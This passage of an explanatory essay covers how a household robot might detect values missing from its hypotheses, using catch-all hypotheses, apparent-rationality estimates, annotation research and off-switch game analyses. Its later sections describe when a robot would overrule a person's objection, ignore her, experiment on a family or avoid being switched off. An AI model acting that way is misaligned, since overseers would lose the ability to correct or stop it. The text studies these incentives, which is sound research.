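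Designers could try to do better than neutrality. If they expect a person with a missing value to object more often than any stated hypothesis predicts, they can spread the catch-all's prediction only over objection rates from 30% to 100%, and her six objections then bring its probability to 53%. They might also use experience, like Salmon's physician, who knows from long practice that a certain appearance on an X-ray film occurs in 90% of patients with a particular disease. A company with robots in thousands of homes could similarly record how often people objected in homes where a missing value later came to light. These records would be a much better basis for a prediction than an even spread, but they would be biased, because they would include only missing values that somebody eventually identified.

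### A range of predictions

Another option is to keep a range of predictions and update all of them, a procedure the philosopher Henry Kyburg describes in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* (1992). The learner starts with a set of probability functions, drops any that gave the observation zero probability, and applies Bayes' rule to each of the rest. The updated set is its new state of belief. Kyburg notes that the statistician Ronald Fisher would not use Bayes' theorem without an exact prior, but Kyburg considers updating a set of functions a natural extension of the theorem.

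Suppose the designers are confident only that a person with a missing value would object at some steady rate between 40% and 80%. After six objections in ten evenings, the catch-all's probability lies between 44% and 69%. After twelve in twenty, it lies between 66% and 94%. The robot can therefore conclude that the catch-all has become much more probable, whichever rate in that range it assumes.

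A wider range gives a weaker conclusion. If the designers allow every steady rate from 0% to 100%, the lower end of the catch-all's probability drops to zero and stays there however long the robot watches, because a person who always objects would not have accepted any plans. If they also allow predictions that do not treat the evenings as independent, the upper end rises to 99.95%, the value for a hypothesis that predicted her exact sequence of answers with certainty. Wenmackers and Romeijn's catch-all contains all of these predictions. A robot that took their definition literally would therefore learn from her six objections only that the catch-all's probability is between 0% and 99.95%.

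The designers thus still have to judge what a missing value looks like, although they can do so less precisely. They also need a new decision rule, because Ramachandran and Amir's method chooses a plan by averaging reward functions with a single set of weights, and a range contains many sets. The robot might, for instance, prepare for the worst case in the range, but that is a more cautious policy than averaging.

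### Checking the fit without a rival

The robot could also do without a catch-all and test its stated hypotheses directly. Cox (1978) arranges statistical methods by how much the user must specify. Full Bayesian decision analysis needs a probability model, a prior, a list of possible decisions and a measure of their value. The pure significance test, which he considers in many ways the most primitive method, needs only the hypothesis under test. Mayo (2000) rejects Bayesian accounts of evidence because they require an exhaustive set of hypotheses, which scientists generally lack, and have no place for the error probabilities scientists often rely on.

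A Bayesian learner can use such a test without giving up its prior. In a posterior predictive check, the learner updates on the evidence as usual, simulates many new records from its updated beliefs, and compares them with the real record on some chosen measure. If few of the simulated records are as extreme as the real one, the model fits badly. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi are prominent advocates of this approach. Sterkenburg and de Heide cite them on the related point that the standard Bayesian account gives a learner no way to expand a model that no longer fits the data.

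After ten evenings, the robot with only H1 and H2 is nearly certain of H2, so it simulates almost all its records from H2. About 4.7% of them contain six or more objections, which is a mild warning. The warning would be much stronger after twelve objections in twenty evenings. So the robot can learn that something is wrong with its hypotheses even as Bayes' rule makes it more certain of one of them.

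The check is lenient because the robot uses the same ten evenings to settle on H2 and to test it. If it instead simulated records from its original beliefs, which favoured H1, only about 1.6% would contain six or more objections.

The result also depends on what the robot had planned to do. The figure of 4.7% assumes that it planned to watch for ten evenings. Suppose it had planned to stop once the person accepted four plans, which happened on the tenth evening. It would then compare its record with others that end at the fourth acceptance, and if H2 is true, only about 2.5% of those contain six or more objections. Bayes' rule gives the same answer under both plans because it uses only what the person actually did. Arbital makes this complaint about significance tests in general, and adds that a researcher who can choose the measure after seeing the data can nearly always find one that makes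 the data look surprising.

Arbital's own proposal, which doesn't require choosing a measure, is to call a hypothesis "strictly confused" if it gives the data a much lower probability than one would expect if the hypothesis were true. When H2 is true, it typically gives a ten-evening record a probability of about 1 in 450, but it gives her actual record about 1 in 5,700. For H1, the figures are about 1 in 26 and 1 in 1.5 million. The robot can therefore tell that H1 is badly confused and H2 slightly so, without any idea of what the alternative might be. A commenter on the article points out that the method is not strictly Bayesian, since it also depends on the probabilities of data that nobody observed.

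This test can miss patterns that a hypothesis fails to predict. A hypothesis that a coin is fair gives every sequence of a given length the same probability, so no sequence can make it strictly confused, even one that keeps alternating between two heads and two tails. Likewise, a robot whose only hypothesis predicted objections on half of all evenings could never fail the test. A posterior predictive check could detect the alternating pattern, but only if someone had thought to measure it.

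None of these checks produces a probability. The robot can learn that H2 fits poorly, but it cannot weigh this against the benefit of cleaning quickly, as it could if it had a catch-all with a probability of 45%. Somebody has to set a threshold at which the robot stops trusting its hypotheses, and any threshold will sometimes mislead. If H2 were true and the threshold were six objections in ten evenings, the robot would raise a false alarm in nearly 5% of ten-evening periods, or about once every seven months.

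Both the checks and the catch-all depend here only on the number of objections, which may be high for reasons unrelated to a missing value. The person might care about speed and the floor, as in H2, but reject plans carelessly when she is tired. Because H2 includes a fixed error rate as well as her values, six careless objections would raise the catch-all exactly as much as six objections to noise.

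## Telling a missing value from a human mistake

An objection that the cleaning robot did not expect can have at least four causes, and only the first calls for a new value. The person may care about something the robot cannot represent, such as noise. She may have slipped, for instance by tapping the wrong button. She may hold a false belief, such as that the robot is about to use bleach on an oak floor. Or the robot may have the wrong model of how she chooses. For example, she may always turn down the first plan to see what else it can offer.

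### Apparent rationality

Designers usually fix the error parameter of the noisily rational model in advance. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had the robot estimate it instead. If someone's behaviour looks careless under all of the robot's hypotheses, the robot probably lacks the right one.

In an example from the 2018 paper, a person pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also brings the arm a little closer to the table, so an ordinary learner concludes that she wants it near the table. But pushing an arm sideways is a poor way to lower it, and a robot that takes this into account has reason to doubt that conclusion. The paper covers physical corrections like this one, and in 2020 Bobu and colleagues extended the method to full demonstrations.

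Their version of the parameter, which corresponds to 1/β, appears below as ρ, for apparent rationality. A person with ρ = 0 chooses at random, and a higher ρ means fewer errors.

The cleaning robot can estimate ρ from the choice formula. Under each hypothesis, let d be how much better off the person is if she accepts the plan than if she objects. She objects with probability 1/(1 + exp(ρd)). Let ρ = 1 stand for her usual level of care. Setting d to 2.20 under H1 (she cares only about speed) and 0.85 under H2 (she also cares about wear on the floor) gives the original objection rates of 10% and 30%.

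She objected on six evenings out of ten. Under both hypotheses the plans suit her, so she would object half the time if she chose at random (ρ = 0) and less often at any higher ρ. The best-fitting ρ is therefore zero under both. If she had objected on only three evenings, the best-fitting ρ would be 1 under H2 and 0.39 under H1, so H2 could explain her record without unusual carelessness.

The robot can also keep a joint belief about her values and rationality. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that ρ = 0 and a 90% probability that ρ = 1, with H1 twice as probable as H2 in either case.

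| Record | Probability of H2 with ρ fixed at 1 | Probability of H2 when the robot estimates ρ | Probability that ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 objections in 10 evenings | 99.3% | 56% | 65% |
| 12 objections in 20 evenings | 99.997% | 39% | 91% |

If a person chooses at random, her values don't affect how likely she is to object. So as the robot becomes more confident that ρ = 0, her objections stop being evidence for or against either hypothesis, and the probability of H2 falls back towards its starting value of one third.

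The last column matches the results for a catch-all that predicts objections on half of all evenings, because the two calculations are the same. Low apparent rationality is in effect a catch-all with a built-in prediction that a person with a missing value will seem to choose at random.

### Estimating it from demonstrations and pushes

In a demonstration, a person guides the arm through a whole movement x. Bobu and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, and the cost of a movement is a weighted sum of its features, θ·Φ(x). The choice formula becomes

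P(x | θ, ρ) = exp(−ρ θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−ρ θ·Φ(x′))

where the sum runs over all possible movements x′. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its joint belief about the weights and ρ.

Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling ρ, so the researchers fix the length of the weight vector θ at one to make the values of ρ comparable across hypotheses. They approximate the sum with a sample of 1,500 movements, and consider only 19 sets of weights and nine values of ρ between 0.01 and 100. If one set of weights explains the demonstration well, the probability concentrates on that set at a high ρ. If none does, the probability spreads over all the sets at the lowest values of ρ.

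This calculation is too slow for physical corrections, where the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing. For these, the robot works in stages:

1. It estimates the movement that the push u would produce, and that movement's features, Φ_new.
2. It finds the gentlest push, u*, that would have produced the same features.
3. It estimates apparent rationality from the effort she wasted:

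   ρ̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

   Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. With k = 7, half a unit of wasted effort gives ρ̂ = 7, while ten units give 0.35.
4. It compares ρ̂ with values from earlier pushes, for which the researchers knew what the person was trying to correct. This gives a probability that the robot's features can explain the new push.
5. It adjusts its weights:

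   θ_new = θ_old − αg(Φ_new − Φ_old)

   Here α is the usual step size, Φ_old describes the movement the robot had planned, and g is a number between 0 and 1.

The factor g, which shrinks the update, is the probability that the robot's features explain the push, given both ρ̂ and the feature values that the push produced. If g is 1, the robot learns as an ordinary learner would, and if g is 0, it keeps its old weights. To calculate g, the researchers had to decide what feature values an unexplained push would produce. They chose a bell curve centred on the robot's current plan, so this method, too, needs someone to supply a prediction for the catch-all.

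### Tests on a seven-joint arm

To test the method on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint arm carrying a cup of coffee from a high shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high apparent rationality, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
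| Keep the cup away from their bodies | No | No preferred weights, and low apparent rationality |
| Keep the cup away from their bodies, from a different starting position | No | For some demonstrations, a confident but wrong conclusion that they were avoiding the laptop; for others, low apparent rationality |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 together |

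The first two results are what the researchers had predicted. In the third case, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so a known feature explained them and the robot failed to notice that one was missing. In the fourth case, the robot made the opposite error. By its formula, the best movement immediately lowers the cup to just above the table and keeps it at that height. Most people lowered it gradually, which made them look careless about a feature the robot did have. Collecting more demonstrations helped in both cases, although in the third it only lowered the robot's confidence in the wrong answer.

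For corrections, another 12 people each pushed the arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during these trials. Afterwards, the researchers varied which features it knew about, so the same push could be explained in one analysis and unexplained in another. Estimated rationality was close to zero for unexplained pushes and significantly higher for explained ones (p = 0.0017). But the unexplained pushes still changed the values of features the robot knew about, so a learner that trusted every push would have drawn false conclusions from them.

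The in-person user study, which first appeared in the 2018 paper, tested the method while the robot was learning. The 12 participants were aged 18 to 30. Ten had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot before. Each taught both a robot that estimated ρ and one that kept it fixed, without knowing how either worked. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Participants saw the desired movement before they started, so the researchers could measure how far the robot's features ended up from the ideal, a quantity they call regret.

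When the robot lacked the feature, estimating ρ significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001) and made the learned weights wander less (p = 0.0025). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.1584). In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated ρ (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of how well each robot completed the task (p = 0.348) and understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly.

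These results support the claim that the method prevents some false learning. They are weaker evidence that it has no downside when the robot has the right features, because a study of 12 people could easily miss a small one. They also do not show how well the method would detect a value its designers had never considered. The researchers calibrated it on pushes that changed the cup's height or angle, among other things, and then tested it on tasks about height and angle.

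### Limits of the method

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot cannot tell a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong model of the person. Someone who always rejects the first plan will look irrational under all of the robot's hypotheses, even if its hypothesis space includes all her values. So will someone who is careless. A low ρ shows that the hypothesized values and the choice model together do not fit the person's behavior, but not which of the two is wrong.

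They think an even bigger problem is that a flexible hypothesis space can explain almost any single input. For example, a cleaning robot with a separate weight for each day of the week could explain any one week of objections as a dislike of cleaning on those days. (Milli and colleagues' obedience test has a similar weakness.) The only solution they see is to collect more, and more varied, input until no single wrong hypothesis can explain all of it. A second week might rule out the weekday explanation, but a robot with thousands of adjustable weights would need much more input.

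*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) describes a different method, which doesn't estimate how rational the human is. Each correction eliminates the hypotheses that conflict with it, and the robot can detect that learning has failed if the true hypothesis was never in the hypothesis space. But if the robot assumes every correction is right, one push in the wrong direction could eliminate the true hypothesis.

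Estimating ρ also does little to help the person whose value is missing. As the cleaning robot becomes more confident that ρ = 0, it returns to its original beliefs, which favour H1, and chooses fast plans that may be just as loud. It no longer misreads her objections as concern for the floor, but it doesn't act on them either. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when ρ is low under every hypothesis, a robot working alongside someone could stop and ask for clarification, while in other settings it might dismiss the correction and carry on. Carrying on would be reasonable after a slip but not after an objection to noise, and the robot can't tell from its estimate of ρ which of the two occurred.

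### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this ambiguity is not a defect of one method. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. Her observed behaviour, or policy, is

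π = p(R)

A learner sees only the policy π and has to recover both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The proof is short, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. So even a learner that could predict everything a person would ever do could not rule out any reward function.

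In the cleaning example, the same ten answers could come from a careful person who hates noise, a careless person who cares only about speed, or a person who loves noise but reliably chooses the opposite of what she wants. Watching the person in new situations does not show which she is, because a planner can be defined for those situations as well.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. They find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

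- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever gives the most immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and her planner picks whatever gives the least.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has a counterpart that reverses both the reward and the planner. The counterpart predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple, but a machine that acted on its reward would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

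They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of human biases would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they reason that it cannot derive from observation.

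Critics reply that this argument would also count against using simplicity in physics. One could describe the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a single law listing everything that happens, yet physicists still rely on simplicity. Critics add that a complex explanation can still be the simplest one available. If human behaviour comes from something like a planner and a reward function, the sensible explanation might be the shortest program that produces it. The absurd explanations would be slightly longer, because they have to reproduce the behaviour and then add something to it.

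This reply weakens the conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann supported with mostly qualitative arguments. The mirror image remains a problem, because it is almost as simple as the original whether or not the conjecture holds. A designer could exclude it by assuming that people do not systematically work against their own wishes, but that would be a normative assumption. There is also little reason to expect the shortest description of a human brain to divide neatly into wants and plans. The dispute matters less for a household robot, because ten evenings of objections would not identify the shortest description of a person's brain.

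The apparent-rationality method depends on the normative assumption that people usually choose well by their own standards. If designers expected people to behave randomly much of the time, a low ρ would be weak evidence of a missing value.

Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far observers can recover an agent's model of the world, including how variables affect one another and determine reward. Behaviour only partly identifies this model, so the cleaning robot's observations might fit both a person who dislikes the plan's effects and a person who is mistaken about them.

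### Asking about neglected features

Intervening is one way to add information. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies people who care about a feature but neglect it while teaching. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or had too much else to think about.

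They give each feature its own rationality parameter, so that the probability of a movement x is

P(x | θ, ρ) ∝ exp(Σ ρᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(x))

where θᵢ is now a reward weight rather than a cost. The demonstrations depend only on the product ρᵢθᵢ. If that product is close to zero, either she does not care about the feature (θᵢ is near zero) or she did not attend to it (ρᵢ is near zero). This is a small, concrete case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

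To find such features, the robot measures how much each one varies across demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it, so a large spread suggests neglect or indifference. The robot learns how much spread counts as large for each feature from simulations in which it knows which features matter. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks her for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or passive data collection. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this kind of detection to choose which preferences to ask people about.

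Both methods assume that the relevant feature is already on a list of candidates. They could therefore help a robot that has a feature for noise but has seen no clear evidence that noise matters to someone. The cleaning robot has no feature for noise, so it can't ask whether noise matters.

### Repetition, reasons and agreement

The cleaning robot could still test the four explanations of an objection without knowing what is missing.

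| Cause of the objection | She sees the same plan again | The robot first explains exactly what the plan will do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | She objects again | She still objects |
| Slip | She usually accepts | She usually accepts |
| False belief about the plan | She objects again | She accepts |
| Habit of rejecting the first plan | She objects if it comes first and accepts if it comes second | The explanation makes no difference |

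Much of the recent evidence on such tests comes from data annotation, in which people label texts or images to train AI systems. Developers have often treated disagreement among annotators as noise and kept the majority's label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, so noise alone could not account for it. Researchers who study people's objections to robots also have to decide whether an unexpected answer is a mistake, although objecting to a robot is different from labelling a sentence.

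In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors caused by difficult items, by lasting differences between people, and by passing lapses such as tiredness. Having the same person label the same item again helps to separate the last two, because a lapse tends to disappear while a lasting difference remains. In one of their examples, an annotator wrongly marks a true claim about vitamin D as false both times. A repeated answer is therefore evidence against a slip, but it may come from a false belief instead of a value. When Chew and colleagues applied their model to a dataset with several annotators per item, they found evidence for all of these sources of error.

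The cleaning robot can also look for objections that cluster in similar situations. Suppose its plan included the hallway outside the child's room on five of the ten evenings, and she objected on all five but on only one of the others. If her six objections had fallen at random, they would have covered all five hallway evenings with probability 5 in 210, or about 2.4%. The robot could notice this from a record of where it had planned to clean, even without a feature for noise. But if it checked 20 unrelated ways of dividing the evenings in half, it would have about a 38% chance of finding at least one pattern this striking by luck. It would need to see the pattern again on later evenings before trusting it.

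*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) uses clustering in this way. In every batch, annotators of political text in Setswana, a southern African language, disagreed most often about whether a passage was negative or neutral. The paper attributes this to indirect criticism that falls between the two labels. In later batches, disagreement rose across all pairs of labels, which the paper attributes to poorer working practices, including labelling on autopilot. By analogy, objections that cluster around the hallway suggest a missing value, while a general rise in objections suggests carelessness.

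A person's reasons for an objection can reveal more than the objection itself. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators labelled posts for hate speech and highlighted the words that had influenced them. Pairs who chose different labels shared 59% of their highlighted words on average, compared with 57% for pairs who agreed, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. They had apparently noticed the same things but set different thresholds for hate speech, which is hard to explain as careless reading. The paper does not claim that this rules out all noise.

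In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators explained each label they gave and later judged whether each explanation was valid. The study collected 7,732 judgements of 1,933 explanations for 500 items. A label counts as real variation if it has a valid explanation, even if most people chose another label, and otherwise as an error. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators of toxic comments reviewed their own disagreements. Their first answers were identical for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and set aside answers that were compatible with each other, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and annotators usually accepted the other reading as valid.

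The cleaning robot could use reasons in the same way. If the person says that bleach will ruin the floor, and the plan involves no bleach, she has a false belief that the robot can correct. If she says the plan is too loud, she has given a reason that neither hypothesis includes. But giving a reason is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with details as trivial as question order.

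Agreement between people is further evidence of a missing value. If a second adult judged the same ten plans separately and objected to the same six, slips would be a poor explanation, because two random sets of six objections would match only once in 210 times. But the two adults could share a false belief or a bias, so agreement does not prove that a value is missing. Disagreement is also weak evidence of a mistake, since one adult may be a light sleeper and the other not.

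*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends feedback or retraining for annotators who ignore their instructions, but clearer instructions when the existing ones left the answer open or the answer depended on personal values. It warns that managers who confuse these cases may apply the wrong remedy. A cleaning robot would make the same mistake if it described its plans badly and then discounted the resulting objections as carelessness.

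Testing whether an objection was a slip is also risky. The robot has to propose the noisy plan again, and if she accepts it by mistake, the noise may wake the child.

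## Acting while the catch-all is likely

While the cleaning robot tries to work out why the person objects, it still has to decide each evening whether to clean. The usual method is to average the candidate reward functions, but the catch-all can't be included in the average because it has a probability but no reward function.

Suppose the catch-all predicts objections on half of all evenings, so that its probability after six objections in ten evenings is 65%. H2 (she cares about speed and floor wear) then has about 35%, and H1 (she cares only about speed) has 0.3%. Suppose also that tonight's plan is worth 10 to her under H1 and 4 under H2, where zero is the worth of not cleaning. If v is the plan's average worth under the catch-all, the expected worth of running it is

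0.0026 × 10 + 0.3488 × 4 + 0.6486 × v ≈ 1.42 + 0.65v

The robot should run the plan if v is above about −2.2 and otherwise leave the floor alone.

Dropping the catch-all from the average still amounts to choosing a v, because the robot would then expect the plan to be worth 4.04, just as if it had set v to 4.04. A very low v is not necessarily cautious either. v has to reflect the difference between cleaning and not cleaning, and not cleaning could also harm something the robot has failed to list, for instance if the child is allergic to dust.

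### Putting a number on the unknown

Economists can assign a utility (what this discussion calls worth) to "none of the above." Karni and Vierø take the list of consequences that a decision maker can describe and add x₀, which stands for any consequence not on the list. With two acts and two known consequences, there are nine combinations of consequences, counting x₀, and the decision maker can fully describe only four of them.

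Economists usually infer utilities from the bets a person would accept, but nobody can promise a prize that may not exist. Karni and Vierø therefore allow bets that pay x₀, meaning whatever new consequence turns up, only in situations where an act does have one. They prove that x₀ has a definite utility if a person's preferences among such bets satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and one further condition. This condition is that her ranking of prizes in situations where a new consequence is discovered does not depend on what she would receive in other situations.

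To find that utility, one looks for a gamble between the best and worst known consequences that she considers exactly as good as x₀. If the gamble yields the best consequence with probability α, then

u(x₀) = α × u(best) + (1 − α) × u(worst)

Suppose the known results of cleaning range from 10 to −10. If α is 40%, the unknown is worth −2, and the robot should run tonight's plan. If α is 35%, the unknown is worth −3, and the robot should not run it. Karni and Vierø also cover people who consider the unknown better or worse than anything they know. They interpret a high utility for the unknown as excitement and a low utility as fear.

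Their example is a sailor choosing between the familiar route from Spain to India, around the Cape of Good Hope, and an untried western route. On the familiar route he expects either to arrive safely or to sink, while the western route might lead to something he cannot describe. He will take the familiar route if he prefers a safe arrival to the unknown and thinks it at least as likely that only the western route would sink him as that only the familiar route would.

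This method fits the cleaning robot poorly because it measures a decision maker's attitude to her own ignorance. The person knows that she minds noise, so her attitude to what she can't describe is irrelevant. The robot can't describe the missing value, but it has no attitudes to measure. Its designers have to choose v, ideally from records of how much harm robots did in other homes before anyone identified the missing value.

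Karni and Vierø also describe a model by Alon (2014), in which a person behaves as if there were one extra situation where every act has its worst obtainable consequence. This would not restrain the cleaning robot. The worst result the robot can foresee for tonight's plan is 4, under H2, so it would set v to 4 and go ahead. Because this worst case is drawn from the known results, it leaves out the harm that the robot has failed to foresee.

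*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) lets the chance of a surprise vary from one action to another. In one example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. Local people begin to breed cobras for the money, many escape, and the snake population grows. The governor's model of the world doesn't include snake breeding, so he cannot account for it, but he could suspect that a new scheme is more likely to surprise him than an old one.

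Leaving aside the details of how beliefs change over time, their formula for the value of an action a is

Value(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × V(a)

Here ξ(a) is the probability that the action leads to a surprise, V(a) is its expected value if it does not, and v* is the value the agent places on learning something unforeseeable. If tonight's plan has a 65% chance of a surprise and an expected value of 4.04 otherwise, the break-even point for v* is again about −2.2. But the robot can now compare this plan with others. Suppose an older plan, which she has often accepted, has a 10% chance of a surprise and an expected value of 3 otherwise. With v* at zero, the older plan is worth 2.7 and tonight's plan about 1.4. The robot should prefer tonight's plan only if v* is above about 2.3.

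Unlike v, v* includes the later benefits of a discovery. A plan that wakes the child may be worth −5 tonight, but if it teaches the robot about noise, every later evening may improve. Halpern and colleagues observe that novelty becomes attractive only when the known options offer little. A positive v* could therefore encourage a household robot to experiment on the family whenever ordinary cleaning seems hardly worthwhile. A designer who does not want this should set v* close to the immediate value of a bad surprise.

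### Letting the person decide

So far, the robot has chosen between cleaning and not cleaning without consulting anyone. It can also propose the plan and let the person's answer settle the matter. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this choice with a simple game. A robot is considering an action whose worth to a person is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

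- It can act at once, bypassing her, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

If π(U) is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the robot can expect from waiting, and the second is the better of its other two options. A perfectly rational person lets the robot proceed only when U is not negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Their reasoning is that she will stop the robot only if stopping is better for her, which is what the robot wants too.

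The formula needs a distribution over what the plan is worth, but it does not need to know why. A catch-all can supply this without describing the missing value. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5 under the catch-all, which makes v zero. If the robot runs the plan without asking, it expects 1.42. If it asks a reliable person, she will approve the plan except in the case where it is worth −5, and the robot expects

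1.42 + 0.6486 × ½ × 5 ≈ 3.04

A robot without a catch-all has no such reason to ask. It gives H2 a probability of 99.3%, and the plan is good for her under both hypotheses the robot considers. It therefore expects a reliable person to approve, so asking earns it the same 4.04 as acting.

Real people make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend the game to a noisily rational person. In the cleaning example, with a β of 4.6, she would reject a plan worth 10 about 10% of the time and a plan worth 4 about 30% of the time, matching the objection rates that H1 and H2 predict. If plans were evenly divided between +5 and −5, she would reject half of them, as the catch-all predicts. The table uses this β for her usual error rate.

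| | Robot without a catch-all | Robot with a 65% catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected worth of running the plan without asking | 4.04 | 1.42 |
| Expected worth of letting a reliable person decide | 4.04 | 3.04 |
| Expected worth of letting her decide, with her usual errors | 2.86 | 1.81 |
| The robot's estimate of the plan's worth after she objects | 4.0 | −0.9 |

The last row shows that after she objects, the robot without a catch-all still thinks the plan is good and has reason to overrule her. The robot with a catch-all now expects the plan to do harm, so it will respect her objection even without a rule requiring it to.

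Her errors could outweigh this advantage if they were frequent enough. If she gave the wrong answer at the same rate for every plan, asking would remain better than acting until that rate reached about 35%. With the noisily rational formula, asking remains better until β reaches about 7.5, when she would misjudge a plan worth −5 about 34% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it has little doubt about what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of it.

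For the case in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they separate the two influences:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is how quickly the probability of her approval rises as the plan improves, and a correction is an answer that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and her answers depend closely on the plan's worth, and less when it strongly favours or opposes the plan and she often overrides it. The cleaning robot's beliefs are not normally distributed, but the comparison is still helpful. Adding the catch-all raises the standard deviation of the plan's worth from about 0.5 to 4.5 and lowers the mean from 4.04 to 1.42, and both changes favour asking.

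Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about the shape of the robot's belief and the pattern of the person's errors. They showed that five numbers are enough: the probability that the plan is good, its average worth if it is good, its average worth if it is bad, and the probability that she answers correctly in each of the two cases. If p is the probability that the plan is good, g and b are the two averages, and r₊ and r₋ are her chances of answering correctly about a good and a bad plan, letting her decide is worth

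p × r₊ × g + (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × b

(Their main theorem prints r₋ where the last probability should be 1 − r₋, but their proof has the correct version.)

Asking the person can be worse than acting only if she sometimes rejects good plans. Approving a bad plan does no extra harm, because the robot would have run it anyway. If she never approved a bad plan, the cleaning robot should keep asking unless she rejected more than 53% of the good ones. An overcautious person can therefore be worth consulting even if she is often wrong.

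*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the earlier game-theoretic version is artificial and leaves the robot unable to learn the person's preferences. The paper instead treats the person's action as a message about those preferences. It similarly concludes that, when the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

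### When asking does not help

The robot has a reason to ask only if it expects the person's answers to depend on what the plan is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if her answers were random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and stopping. This matters because the catch-all and the hypothesis that she chooses at random both reach a probability of 65% after her six objections, but they lead to opposite actions.

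If the robot suspects a missing value, letting her decide raises the plan's expected worth from 1.42 to 1.81. If it suspects random choice, it goes back to favouring H1 and expects the plan to be worth 6.6. Letting her decide would reduce this to 3.6, so designers who treat the unexplained part of her behaviour as random give the robot a strong reason to ignore her.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The second applies to any robot without a hypothesis for what a person cares about. A catch-all helps with tonight's decision, since an objection lowers the robot's estimate of tonight's plan. But the robot does not learn that noise was the problem, so tomorrow it may propose a different plan that is just as loud.

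The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows what the plan is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption and finds that a machine assisting a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off, because it may know things she does not. For example, if the cleaning robot had detected broken glass on the kitchen floor and could not tell her, it might do better to clean than to accept her refusal. A robot that explains its plans properly would seldom face this choice.

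The even split between +5 and −5 assumes that tonight's plan is unrelated to the plans she rejected before. If it closely resembles them, the robot should assign −5 a higher probability, which lowers v and strengthens the case for asking or leaving the floor alone.

### Fully updated deference

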